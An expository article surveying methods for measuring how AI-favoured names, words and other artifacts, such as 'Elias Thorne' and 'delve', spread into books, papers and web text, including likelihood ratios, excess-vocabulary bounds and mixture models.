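# Measuring how AI-originated artifacts spread into human culture

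## What spreads from AI models, and what there is to measure

AI-originated artifacts are words, names, phrases, references, pieces of code and other items whose present spread began with the output of AI models. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, linguists, economists, computer scientists and journalists have counted such items in academic papers, web pages, book catalogues, code repositories, search statistics and speech. Some want to know how much of the text in a journal or the stock of a shop was written by AI, and others whether people have begun to write and talk like AI models. A rising count can look like evidence of either, and much of the work in this field goes into finding out which it is.

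The name Elias Thorne is a small example. In *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author*, the software engineer Daniel May asked eight models from unrelated laboratories for a story. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those named him Elias. May also found an Elias Thorne on Amazon, listed as the author of an alternative-medicine cancer handbook, a guide to the YouTube algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a thriller. According to Google Trends, searches for the name were flat from 2015 to late 2025 and peaked in early 2026. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Elara Voss, another name that models favour, is listed as the author of two papers in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The Amazon listings are evidence that somebody put machine-made books on sale, and the papers are evidence that somebody got an invented person into a scholarly index.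 The searches are evidence only that people typed a name, perhaps because they had seen one of the books or wondered why chatbots kept producing it.

### How a model acquires habits

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the computer draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. For OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this was about 3.9 billion documents, most of them written by people. In post-training, they adjust the model again, on far less material, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. This stage includes learning from human feedback,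 in which raters choose between two answers and developers make answers like the preferred ones more probable.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether this tuning makes models overuse certain words. They had an untuned and a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the untuned version's output and 51.4 times in the tuned version's. They then showed people pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but differed in how many of the tuned version's overused words they contained. Raters chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of cases.

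That is a slight preference, but tuning can enlarge a slight preference a great deal. In the standard mathematical account, the tuned model's probability for a text is proportional to

probability before tuning × exp(reward / β)

where the reward scores how much raters like the text and β is a setting that holds the tuned model close to the original. Under the usual statistical model of paired choices, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.05, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of the preferred text nearly sevenfold. The experiment does not settle the matter, since the two Llama versions differed in other ways too and Juzek and Ward had to exclude almost half of their participants. The formula does have a further consequence, which *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) draws out: if a model already writes as people write,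 any reward that varies from text to text moves it away from them, even when people supplied all the texts and all the preferences.

Very little training material may be enough to give a model a habit. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts as plain as "Write a story" and found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". They then searched the post-training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, and found that only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of these words. The share was 3.0% among the example answers, 8.0% among the preference pairs and 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning, the last stage, in which the model's own attempts are scored. It is still unclear why so few stories had so much influence. It is less surprising that models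 from different companies share habits. As the newsletter writer Max Read pointed out in 2025, the companies train on much the same public text, and probably on one another's output.

This need not matter to someone who asks for one story and gets a serviceable name, because the effect appears only across many stories. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated stories with 20 models and found that, under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. A list of about fourteen equally common names would give the same rate. When millions of people get names from lists that short, those names become conspicuous wherever the resulting texts accumulate.

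### What kinds of artifact there are

The artifacts that researchers count differ most in how common they were before AI models. Coined names were almost unknown. Read found no person in the United States called Elara Voss, and no character of that name in any book from before 2023, so nearly every later occurrence is evidence of AI influence. Favoured words such as "nuanced" and "delve" are ordinary English, so only a rise in their use is evidence. References to papers or journals that do not exist should have had a frequency of zero, but people also garbled and invented references before 2022. Model-written code can be the easiest to identify, because some coding agents sign their commits (saved sets of changes to a program), although users can switch the signature off.

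A marker is anything a researcher counts as a sign of model output. It may be one of these artifacts or a feature of style that only software can detect reliably, such as how predictable the wording is.

### Machine deposit, human uptake and commentary

Machine deposit is model-made material that someone places in a venue for human work, such as a shop, a journal or a repository. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, that were attributed to two nonexistent journals. The uploaders registered 991 of them in March 2026.

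Human uptake is people using an artifact themselves, without a model producing it for them at that moment. An example would be a lecturer who says "delve" in an unscripted talk after picking up the word from a year of reading chatbot prose. Uptake is the hardest of the three to observe. Most research on the influence of models has studied writing, which a model may have produced, and Juzek and Ward could point to only a few studies of speech.

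Commentary is any mention of an artifact, by a person or a machine, that discusses it as an AI phenomenon, and it multiplies quickly. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* drew on May's observations and on Hamilton and Mimno's paper. Dellinger (2026) then retold the story for Gizmodo in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*. An AI-generated news summary, PulseAugur's *AI models frequently generate the same character, Elias Thorne, in stories*, repeated the name and wrongly attached the 88% figure to examples such as "Elias Thorne". That figure is the share of stories containing any of eleven words, and "Elias" alone was in 26.5% of the stories. Each of these pages adds to a count of the name on the web, although none of them is a work of fiction that uses it.

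Any count therefore has at least four parts:

observed count = baseline + machine deposit + human uptake + commentary

The baseline is the frequency the marker would have had without AI models. It includes real people called Elena Vasquez, who share their name with one of the default characters of Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers cannot work out the sizes of the four unknown parts from a single total, so they must also study a venue where one part is unlikely to occur, compare the marker with names that no model favours, or read the texts and remove commentary that mentions chatbots.

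Some cases are still hard to classify. If a novelist takes her heroine's name from a chatbot and writes everything else herself, the name is a machine deposit of one word. Another novelist who calls his heroine Elara because he keeps seeing the name in new e-books is a case of human uptake, even though the text of the two books could be identical. Reader reviews pose a similar problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines what reviewers write about books they suspect of machine authorship, and a rise in such accusations could come from more machine-written books or from warier readers.

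### From a marker to an estimate

A researcher chooses a marker and a data source, sets a baseline, counts, corrects the count for error and interprets the result. A poor choice early on can decide the outcome. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Self-publishing authors often do without ISBNs, the standard numbers that publishers obtain for their books. A researcher who counted ISBNs would have seen a fall from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

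In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors, programs that classify text by its style, on 5.1 million web pages captured between January 2019 and August 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Those from before 2022 served as the baseline. Almost no model-written text existed then, so nearly everything the detectors flagged was a false alarm. To correct the later counts, the researchers estimated how often each detector raised false alarms and how often it missed model text, using benchmark texts of known origin for the misses. They then weighted the sample to match the whole archive. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. This figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so it is not the share of the web written by models.

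Studies of single words and names use two simpler measures. Document frequency is the share of documents that contain the marker at least once. Parts per million is the number of occurrences per million words.

Suppose a fiction site publishes 10,000 stories a year of about 1,000 words each, or 10 million words. Before language models, two stories a year had a character called Elias, which is close to the rate Hamilton and Mimno report for human-written stories on Reddit (50 in 272,600). This year 100 of the 10,000 stories come from models, and 26 of those contain the name, in line with the 26.5% in their sample. The total is 28 stories:

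| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document frequency | 28 of 10,000 stories | 0.28% |
| Baseline | 2 of 10,000 stories | 0.02% |
| Excess frequency | 0.28% minus 0.02% | 0.26 percentage points |
| Parts per million, at six uses per story | 168 uses in 10 million words | 16.8 |

The name is now fourteen times as common as before, although models wrote only one story in a hundred. A rare marker can therefore rise steeply even when models write little of the text. The baseline here is the old rate. If the name had already been becoming more common, a researcher would project that trend forward and subtract the projected value.

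The two measures can also rank markers differently. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, "Elias" has the higher document frequency, at 26.5% against 16.7% for "Mara", but "Mara" has the higher rate per million words, at 5,200 against 2,428 for "Elias". These figures work out to about twenty uses of the name in each story with a Mara and about six in each story with an Elias. One long text that repeats a name many times can inflate the rate per million words while barely changing document frequency. Document frequency has its own weakness, since longer documents have more chances to contain any given word.

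### Stock and flow, production and readership

The 24% that Visokay and colleagues measured is a share of a stock, which is everything present in the archive at one time. The search-marketing firm Graphite measured a share of a flow, which is what appears during a period, when it classified 49.9% of new online articles in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. Both figures can be right. If 1,000 human-written pages exist and 100 new ones appear, half of them written by models, the AI share is 50% of the flow but only 4.5% of the stock. The AI share of the stock keeps rising as long as the AI share of the flow is higher. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported, from Graphite's data, that the AI share of new articles had hovered around half since early 2025. Over nearly the same period, the AI share of the stock that Visokay and colleagues measured grew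 by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

The comparison is still loose. Graphite sampled only English-language articles and listicles and counted those written mainly by a model, whereas the stock figure covers all languages and many kinds of page, and includes text that a model only edited. For English pages alone, the stock figure was 32.8%.

AI text also makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is produced. In the sample of self-published fiction used in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), titles with substantial AI text made up 20% of the books, 12.1% of the sales and 10% of the books in the top 5% by sales. Graphite found in 2025 that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search, although models were producing about half of new articles on the web.

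Visokay and colleagues used links to study readership. They ranked sites by PageRank, a score that can be read as the share of time a person following links at random would spend on each site. Model text was present on 11.6% of pages in the group of sites with the highest PageRank and 27.5% in the group with the lowest, so a person following links at random would encounter less model text than a plain count of pages suggests. A small readership can still matter, depending on who the readers are. The Elias Thorne cancer handbook ranked around 2.7 millionth among all books on Amazon when May looked it up, but 18th in Oncology Nursing.

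## Choosing markers that point to model output

A word or name is useful as a marker if models write it far more often than people do. To find such words, researchers generate a large amount of text with models and compare its word frequencies with those of similar human text written before models could have contributed.

### Finding candidates

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with words that had already spread. They counted words in 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database and found about 7,300 that were significantly more frequent in 2024 than in 2020. Working down from the largest increases, they selected 50 words, skipping those such as "omicron" whose rise had an obvious explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21, including "delve" and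 "intricate", were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. This comparison excluded "mash", whose use in PubMed had risen tenfold, because ChatGPT does not overuse it.

Picking marker words because they rose in PubMed works well for explaining a rise but less well for measuring one. Those words will show a rise there whatever the cause, and part of it may be chance. Choosing the words from model output alone avoids this problem.

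Hamilton and Mimno did this for fiction. They generated 20,000 stories by giving each of five minimal prompts 1,000 times to a small version of OLMo 3, to GPT-5.4 Mini, to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to Claude Haiku 4.5. They used another model to extract the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. They kept the words that at least half of the models had produced and discarded incoherent ones, which left 663. A statistical test for breaks in the frequency curve then separated the 11 most common words from the rest. For comparison, they used 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, about 287 million words. The rates below are per million words and cover five of the 11 words.

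| Word | Novels | Four models together | Ratio | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 2,428 | 899 | 9.3 (Claude) | 10,752 (Gemini) |
| Mara | 3.9 | 5,200 | 1,333 | 0.5 (Gemini) | 10,718 (GPT) |
| Elara | under 0.05 | 1,221 | over 24,000 | 2.6 (Claude) | 6,626 (OLMo) |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 3,005 | 546 | 1,328 (GPT) | 9,012 (Claude) |
| mayor | 28 | 198 | 7 | 0 (Claude) | 312 (GPT) |

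### How much one name proves

The 899 for "Elias" is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the evidence if a model wrote the text divided by its probability if a person did. It applies to one word drawn at random. Judging a whole story requires the ratio for stories, because a writer who names a character Elias will keep using the name, and the later uses add almost no evidence. Hamilton and Mimno's count of human-written stories on Reddit makes it possible to calculate that ratio. Those stories average about 675 words and the models' about 640, so the difference in length hardly affects the ratio.

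likelihood ratio = 26.5% of model stories ÷ (50 ÷ 272,600) of human stories = 26.5% ÷ 0.0183% ≈ 1,445

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model wrote a story containing the name are the odds for any story in the collection multiplied by this ratio. If models wrote 1% of the stories, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to nearly 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. If models wrote one story in 10,000, the probability is only 13%, because people still created most of the characters called Elias.

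These figures also assume that the models in the collection behaved as they did in the experiment, where nobody told them anything about the plot. Real users specify settings and characters, and often names. Suppose that only 0.5% of the model-written stories in a collection contain an Elias. The ratio falls to 27, and the same name then proves much less:

| Share of stories written by models | Probability of a model author if 26.5% of model stories contain "Elias" | If 0.5% do |
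|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 94% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 13% | 0.3% |

The absence of the name is weak evidence in either case, since even in the experiment almost three-quarters of the stories had no Elias. Using all 11 words catches 88.3% of the model stories, but a match is then weaker evidence. At most 1.4% of human stories contain any of the words, based on the sum of their Reddit counts, so the ratio for the whole list is 62 or a little more. Multiplying the ratios of several words found in one story would not recover the lost strength, because multiplication is valid only for independent evidence, and a story with a lighthouse usually has a keeper too, whoever wrote it.

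### Models, prompts and languages

A likelihood ratio is specific to a model, a set of prompts and a language. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Elias" only about three times as often as novelists do. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote "Mara" less often than novelists, so finding the name in a text is weak evidence that this model didn't write it. "Lighthouse" has a lower average ratio than either name but is much more reliable across models. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, which used it least, did so about 240 times as often as the novels.

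In *AI Names*, Voss showed how much a model's choice of names depends on the prompt. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name various characters in a novel, a hundred times each. It named "a software developer" Marcus Chen all 100 times. It gave "the protagonist" that name only once, and its most common choice, Mara Chen, came up just 11 times. Plumbers tended to be called Frank or Mario.

The human rate in the ratio also varies. In the German stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, 10.0% of named characters were called Elias, but the name is also popular among people in Germany, and 0.7% of newborns in Berlin's 2023 register have it. The comparison is rough, since novelists and parents choose names differently, but it suggests a ratio nearer 14 than 1,000. A model's habits also often don't carry over from one language to another. "Tiber" was the top name for Google's Gemma 3 in English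 but was not among its leading names in Spanish or French.

### Default names by model family

Because models differ in this way, a name can sometimes indicate which family of models produced it. Brzozowski and Chung looked for such default names with three sets of prompts. The first set had 30 prompts asking for one invented expert, such as a short biography of a marine biologist. The second had 30 asking for two, such as the names of two scientists who share a laboratory, and the third asked for trios. The researchers gave one or more of these sets to nine versions of Claude, a range of GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

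Gemini called its single expert Aris Thorne in 93% of responses and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of the responses to the pair prompts. The GPT models' most characteristic name was Elara Voss, at 23% at most, with no regular partner. Claude's was Elena Vasquez, often with Marcus Chen and, in one version, with Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo as a third. The results for Claude, in order of release, were:

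| Version | Elena Vasquez, single prompts | Elena Vasquez, pair prompts | Both Vasquez and Chen, pair prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% |

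With 30 responses per cell, one response changes a rate by more than three percentage points, and the 23% for the pair in Sonnet 4 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 41%. The paper also gives inconsistent rates for a single expert in Sonnet 4. The 66% appears elsewhere as 67%, presumably the same 20 responses out of 30 rounded differently, but a third passage gives 73%, which would be 22 out of 30.

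The decline in single-prompt answers was not monotonic, although Brzozowski and Chung describe it that way. The Sonnet models dropped from 66% to 6% in one step and stayed there, while the Opus models went from 30% to 16%, back up to 30%, and down again to 10%. The figures for pairs fell more steadily. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the fall to active suppression by the developer, but their evidence consists of model outputs, and a new round of training could change the names a model favours without anyone intending it. A fall under these prompts also doesn't mean that the name has gone. Sonnet 4.5 never produced Marcus Chen in answer to the 30 single prompts, one of which asked for a computer scientist, yet it gave Voss that name 100 times out of 100 for a software developer.

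The paper's other main claim is that the names appear together far more often than chance would produce. This is doubtful for Sonnet 4. If 60% of responses contain Vasquez and 30% contain Chen, independent choices would put both in 18% of responses, or five to six out of 30, and the actual number was seven. The evidence is stronger for the later models. In Sonnet 4.5, independent choices would produce less than one joint appearance on average, and there were three. But the names don't need to be correlated for the pair to be useful for detection. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez and others are called Marcus Chen, but human writers would very rarely put the two together, so the pair has a much lower baseline than either name alone. This is why the researchers could use it as a search term for machine-made pages and papers.

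### What happens when a name is suppressed

Brzozowski and Chung report that "Priya" replaced "Elena" in later Claude output. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied this kind of replacement directly. They compared ordinary prompting with seven ways of making names more varied, using 44,782 stories in four languages, most of them written around five given pictures or words. In one method, they gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them.

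The probability of a shared name splits into a part due to the model's established favourites and a part due to new ones. Listing forbidden names in the prompt reduced the first part from 7.0% to 0.2% and raised the second from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 stopped using Tiber and named 44 characters Hemlock in about 200 stories. Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. In Ministral 3, the new favourite, Veyra, was more common (42 characters) than the old one, Elias, had been (30). Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters before the ban, but under it produced 78 called Zorvath.

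The paper calls this a balloon effect, since squeezing one place makes another bulge. The comparison exaggerates a little, because total concentration still fell by about three-quarters. But tracking a fixed list of names would badly mislead a researcher, because the count of "Elara" could collapse while the number of machine-written stories stayed the same. If the researcher samples the models again and finds the replacement names, these are often better markers than the originals, since few novelists have named a character Zorvath. With the ban in place, the share of characters in English stories whose first names appear in US Social Security records fell from 52% to 20%.

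Training the model to avoid its usual names has a similar result. *Antislop* (2025) describes software that finds the patterns a model overuses and trains the model to avoid them. A version of Gemma 3 trained this way still used Tiber more than any other name, though less often than before. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues also banned its 20 most common names, it produced 51 characters called Fitzwilliam. Their own method comes closer to removing the marker. The model writes the story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, and a program picks a set it has seldom used. This reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The model has to process and generate about three times as much text per story, which someone mass-producing cheap e-books may not want to pay for.

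### Why models favour certain words

A researcher who knew where these habits came from could predict which would last. Juzek and Ward found their 21 words far less often in preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection made up mostly of news than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which suggests that models don't simply repeat what is common in their training text. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the Nigerian and other African workers who rate answers for AI companies. They found no regional variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common, but most of their regional samples had only about a million words, which is very little for studying rare words.

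OLMo 3's training data is open, so the names in its stories can be compared with the names in the fiction it was trained on. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" 4.0 times per million words in the pre-training fiction, 52.7 times in the post-training fiction and 893 times in OLMo's own stories. For "Elara" the three figures are 1.2, 108 and 6,626. Both names are more common in the post-training fiction than in the pre-training fiction, but the model still wrote "Elias" 17 times and "Elara" 61 times as often as the post-training fiction did. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which are common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves mild tales about lighthouses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues credit them with tracing the habit to its source documents. This overstates the result, because nobody has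 retrained the model without the stories that contain the 11 words to see whether "Elias" disappears.

The data does not explain the rates, so tuning may be the cause. Juzek and Ward gave human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them to Llama 2 before and after tuning, and measured how unpredictable the text was to each model. The untuned model's scores were almost equal, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable to the tuned model, at 0.89 against 1.05 for the human ones. Tuning had evidently moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's way of writing, but the test covers the whole style and cannot isolate the favoured words.

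Human raters are an obvious possible source of these word preferences within the tuning process, but experiments with them have given less clear results. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words and showed no overall preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they significantly preferred the version without it, perhaps because they already knew it as a chatbot word. For the later experiment, Juzek and Ward removed texts containing the best-known AI words. Raters then chose the abstract with more favoured words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters take certain words as a sign of quality, which would fit a slight preference for words that people have not yet learned to distrust.

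Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, points to an earlier stage of training. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When told to "pick a word", they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words they gave. In three series of open models with copies saved at successive stages of tuning, the largest shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Later stages changed little. One-word answers differ greatly from scientific prose, but the result weakens the case for blaming raters, because Llama's tuned versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and training on raters' judgements, and comparing them with the untuned versions cannot separate the two effects.

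The best-documented case involves both stages. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into why its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The automatic reward used to train this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As the words became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them, and OpenAI found many examples in the data for the supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which a reward favours a word, the model produces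 it more often, and some of that output becomes example text for later training. No comparable account exists for "delve" or Elias, because the developers of the models involved have not published the necessary records.

### Tests of a good marker

A good marker should be almost absent from human text. "Elara" meets this standard, and so does the pairing of Vasquez with Chen. Words that models favour are much worse markers, partly because they are ordinary English. Juzek and Ward also found that almost all of their 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the researcher has to estimate a rising baseline. A near-zero baseline leaves little room for error, although the researcher should still search older text to confirm it.

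Models must also produce the marker often under the prompts that people use. In Parikh's census, "oak" made up 95% of answers to a request for a tree, but it is useless as a marker because people write about oaks too. "Serendipity" is rarer in human writing, but it made up 46% of answers to one odd question, which doesn't show how often models use the word in an essay. A researcher who wants to find machine-written thrillers should sample models by asking them for thrillers.

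A marker specific to one model or period can help show which model or period a text came from, as well as that a machine was involved. Elena Rodriguez was an earlier Claude default. Brzozowski and Chung still found the name in 16% of Opus 4's answers, but in none from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, so pages full of Rodriguezes probably come from an older model than pages full of Vasquezes. Such links need checking against more than one study. Brzozowski and Chung attribute Elara Voss to GPT, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also named a protagonist Elara Voss three times in a hundred, and of the four models that wrote about lighthouses, OLMo used "Elara" most.

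Finally, the marker should be little known. Once people have read about a word, some writers delete it, and articles about it add to the count. Developers may also suppress it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the reward that led its models to mention goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. The most distinctive markers are the most likely to attract this attention, so a study that runs for several years needs to collect fresh samples from each new model and keep some markers secret until the counting is over.

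## Estimating AI use from shifts in word frequency

Researchers can use the frequency of their chosen markers in a collection to estimate prevalence, the share of the texts that a model wrote or edited. They can estimate how often a word would have appeared without AI models and attribute the excess to the models. They can also compare the collection with samples of human and model text and find the mix of the two that fits it best. Both methods produce an estimate for the whole collection but don't identify which texts a model wrote or edited.

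### Excess words

The first method comes from epidemiology. During the Covid pandemic, researchers estimated the death toll by calculating how many more people died than expected from earlier years, so they did not have to establish the cause of each death. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to word frequencies in 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts published between 2010 and 2024.

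They began with each word's document frequency in each year. To project a word's frequency in 2024, they took its frequency in 2022 and added twice the increase since 2021, if there had been one:

expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × max(2022 frequency − 2021 frequency, 0)

They left out 2023 because models might already have affected that year's abstracts. Under this rule, a word that appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022 has an expected frequency of 1.6% in 2024. If it had fallen from 1.2% to 1.0%, the expected frequency would be 1.0%, because the rule never projects a fall. For declining words, this tends to make the baseline too high and the excess too small, which is safer than the opposite error when estimating a minimum.

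They then compared the observed frequency, p, with the expected frequency, q, in two ways:

difference: δ = p − q

ratio: r = p ÷ q

A word's excess frequency is its observed frequency minus its expected frequency. It is largest for common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts in 2024 was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The ratio of observed to expected frequency highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected but still appeared in only a small fraction of abstracts.

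A large excess can have causes other than AI. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as common as expected in 2015, and "zika" was 40 times as common as expected in 2017. Kobak and colleagues therefore separated topic words, which name what a paper is about, from style words, which a writer could replace without changing the subject. They labelled all 900 words that had a marked excess in any year from 2013 to 2024, without seeing each word's year. Excess words during the pandemic were nearly all topic words, such as "remdesivir", and their number peaked at 190 in 2021. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs such as "underscore". A new disease or laboratory technique would not explain this sudden rise in style words.

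### Why the excess is a lower bound

Under certain assumptions, prevalence is at least as large as the difference. To see why, we can sort all the abstracts from one year that contain the word into two piles.

1. The first pile holds the abstracts that would have contained the word even if AI models did not exist. If the projection is right, they make up at most q of all abstracts.
2. The second pile holds the abstracts that contain the word only because models exist. If people's own vocabulary has not changed, a model must have written or edited every one of them. Their share of all abstracts therefore cannot exceed the prevalence, π.
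3. The two piles together make up p, so p ≤ q + π, and therefore π ≥ p − q.

The argument needs document frequency, because one repetitive abstract could inflate a rate per million words.

Lee (2026), in the working paper *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the method to 398,296 abstracts from the Korea Citation Index, a national database of journals. The verb *sisahada*, "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of abstracts from January to August 2026. Extending a straight line fitted to its frequencies from 2018 to 2022 gives an expected 5.3%. The verb was about four times as common as expected, an excess of 16.1 percentage points. If the assumptions hold, a model wrote or edited at least 16.1% of the abstracts from those months. An AI agent wrote the paper's code and English text under Lee's direction, and Lee has released the code and the frequency tables.

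The true number could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without using this verb. The bound also doesn't measure how much the model did. If an author writes an abstract alone and a chatbot adds the verb while polishing it, the abstract counts in full.

The assumption about people's own vocabulary is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that in 6% of abstracts the authors used the verb themselves because they had picked it up from model-written text. No model touched those abstracts, so the lower bound on prevalence falls from 16.1% to 10.1%. Strictly, then, the excess is a lower bound on model use and human uptake combined. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, and suppose that uptake is much smaller and slower. Uptake may not be zero, since *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in AI-associated words in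 unscripted podcasts, where a model is unlikely to have supplied the wording.

### Combining words

The words most typical of models give very low bounds on AI use. In July 2024 the linguist Mark Liberman made this point about an early version of the PubMed study, which estimated that models had processed at least 10% of abstracts. He calculated in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* that all forms of "delve" together appeared in 0.59% of that year's PubMed citations. Even if ChatGPT had produced all of them, that would be far short of 10%. He also showed that word use in PubMed drifts for decades at a time. "Explore" had been gaining on "investigate" for about 25 years, and "delve" on "explore" since 2009.

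Drift cannot explain the rise of "delve", which by Liberman's own count became nearly seventeen times as common from 2022 to 2024. Drift is a more serious problem for common words, which account for the large differences. Liberman found that "potential" was only 1.13 times as common in 2024 as in 2022, a rise small enough that it could have ordinary causes.

Kobak and colleagues get round this by combining many words. For a set of words G, they calculate

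excess of the set = P − Q

where P is the observed share of abstracts containing at least one word from G, and Q is the expected share. The proof works as before, with "contains a word from the set" in place of "contains the word". Adding up the excesses of the separate words would not work, because an abstract with five of them would count five times.

The first set contained 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and had an excess of 13.6 percentage points. The second contained ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", and had an excess of 13.4 points. The average, 13.5%, is the paper's lower bound for AI use in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The result for the rare words answers much of Liberman's objection, because it does not depend on small changes in very common words. The agreement between the two sets adds only limited support for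 the estimate, because both rely on the same abstracts and the same two baseline years.

This was the first large application of the method, and later work has produced a higher estimate. Lee cites a follow-up by members of the same group, which estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had model vocabulary somewhere in their full text.

Adding words to the set can reduce the bound. In half of the Korean journals, the best word had an excess of 16.3 points in 2026 and the best five together had 24.6, but the best fifty had only 7.6. The expected share for those fifty words was 89.9%, so the observed share could exceed it by at most 10.1 points. Researchers therefore look for either a few common words or many rare ones.

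### The mixture model

The second method gives an estimate of prevalence itself. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used it on 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The method treats the collection as a mixture of human text and model text, each with its own word frequencies. Researchers learn the human frequencies from papers written before ChatGPT and the model frequencies from text they generate themselves. They then look for the weight π that makes the real collection most probable, by maximising

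sum over all texts of log[(1 − π) × P(text if human) + π × P(text if model)]

This is called maximum likelihood. In practice the calculation uses many words, but a single word is enough to show how it works. Suppose we record only whether each abstract contains the word. People who do not use models include it at rate q, and models include it at rate s. The best-fitting weight is then the one that makes the predicted frequency equal the observed frequency:

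p = (1 − π) × q + π × s, so π = (p − q) ÷ (s − q)

The lower bound is closely related to this formula. If models put the word into every abstract, s would be 100% and π would take its smallest possible value, which for *sisahada* is 16.1 ÷ 94.7, or 17.0%. This is slightly above the 16.1% from the sorting argument because the mixture model also assumes that authors who do not use models use the word at the old average rate.

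Any estimate above this minimum depends on s, which varies with the model and the prompt. Lee measured it by having models produce Korean abstracts from 2019 material, 100 for each combination of model and task below. Putting these rates into the one-word formula gives very different results:

| How the model produced the abstracts | Share containing *sisahada* | Implied prevalence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
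| Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them from titles | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them from titles | 27% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote real abstracts as if they were rough drafts | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna polished real abstracts | 11% | over 100% |

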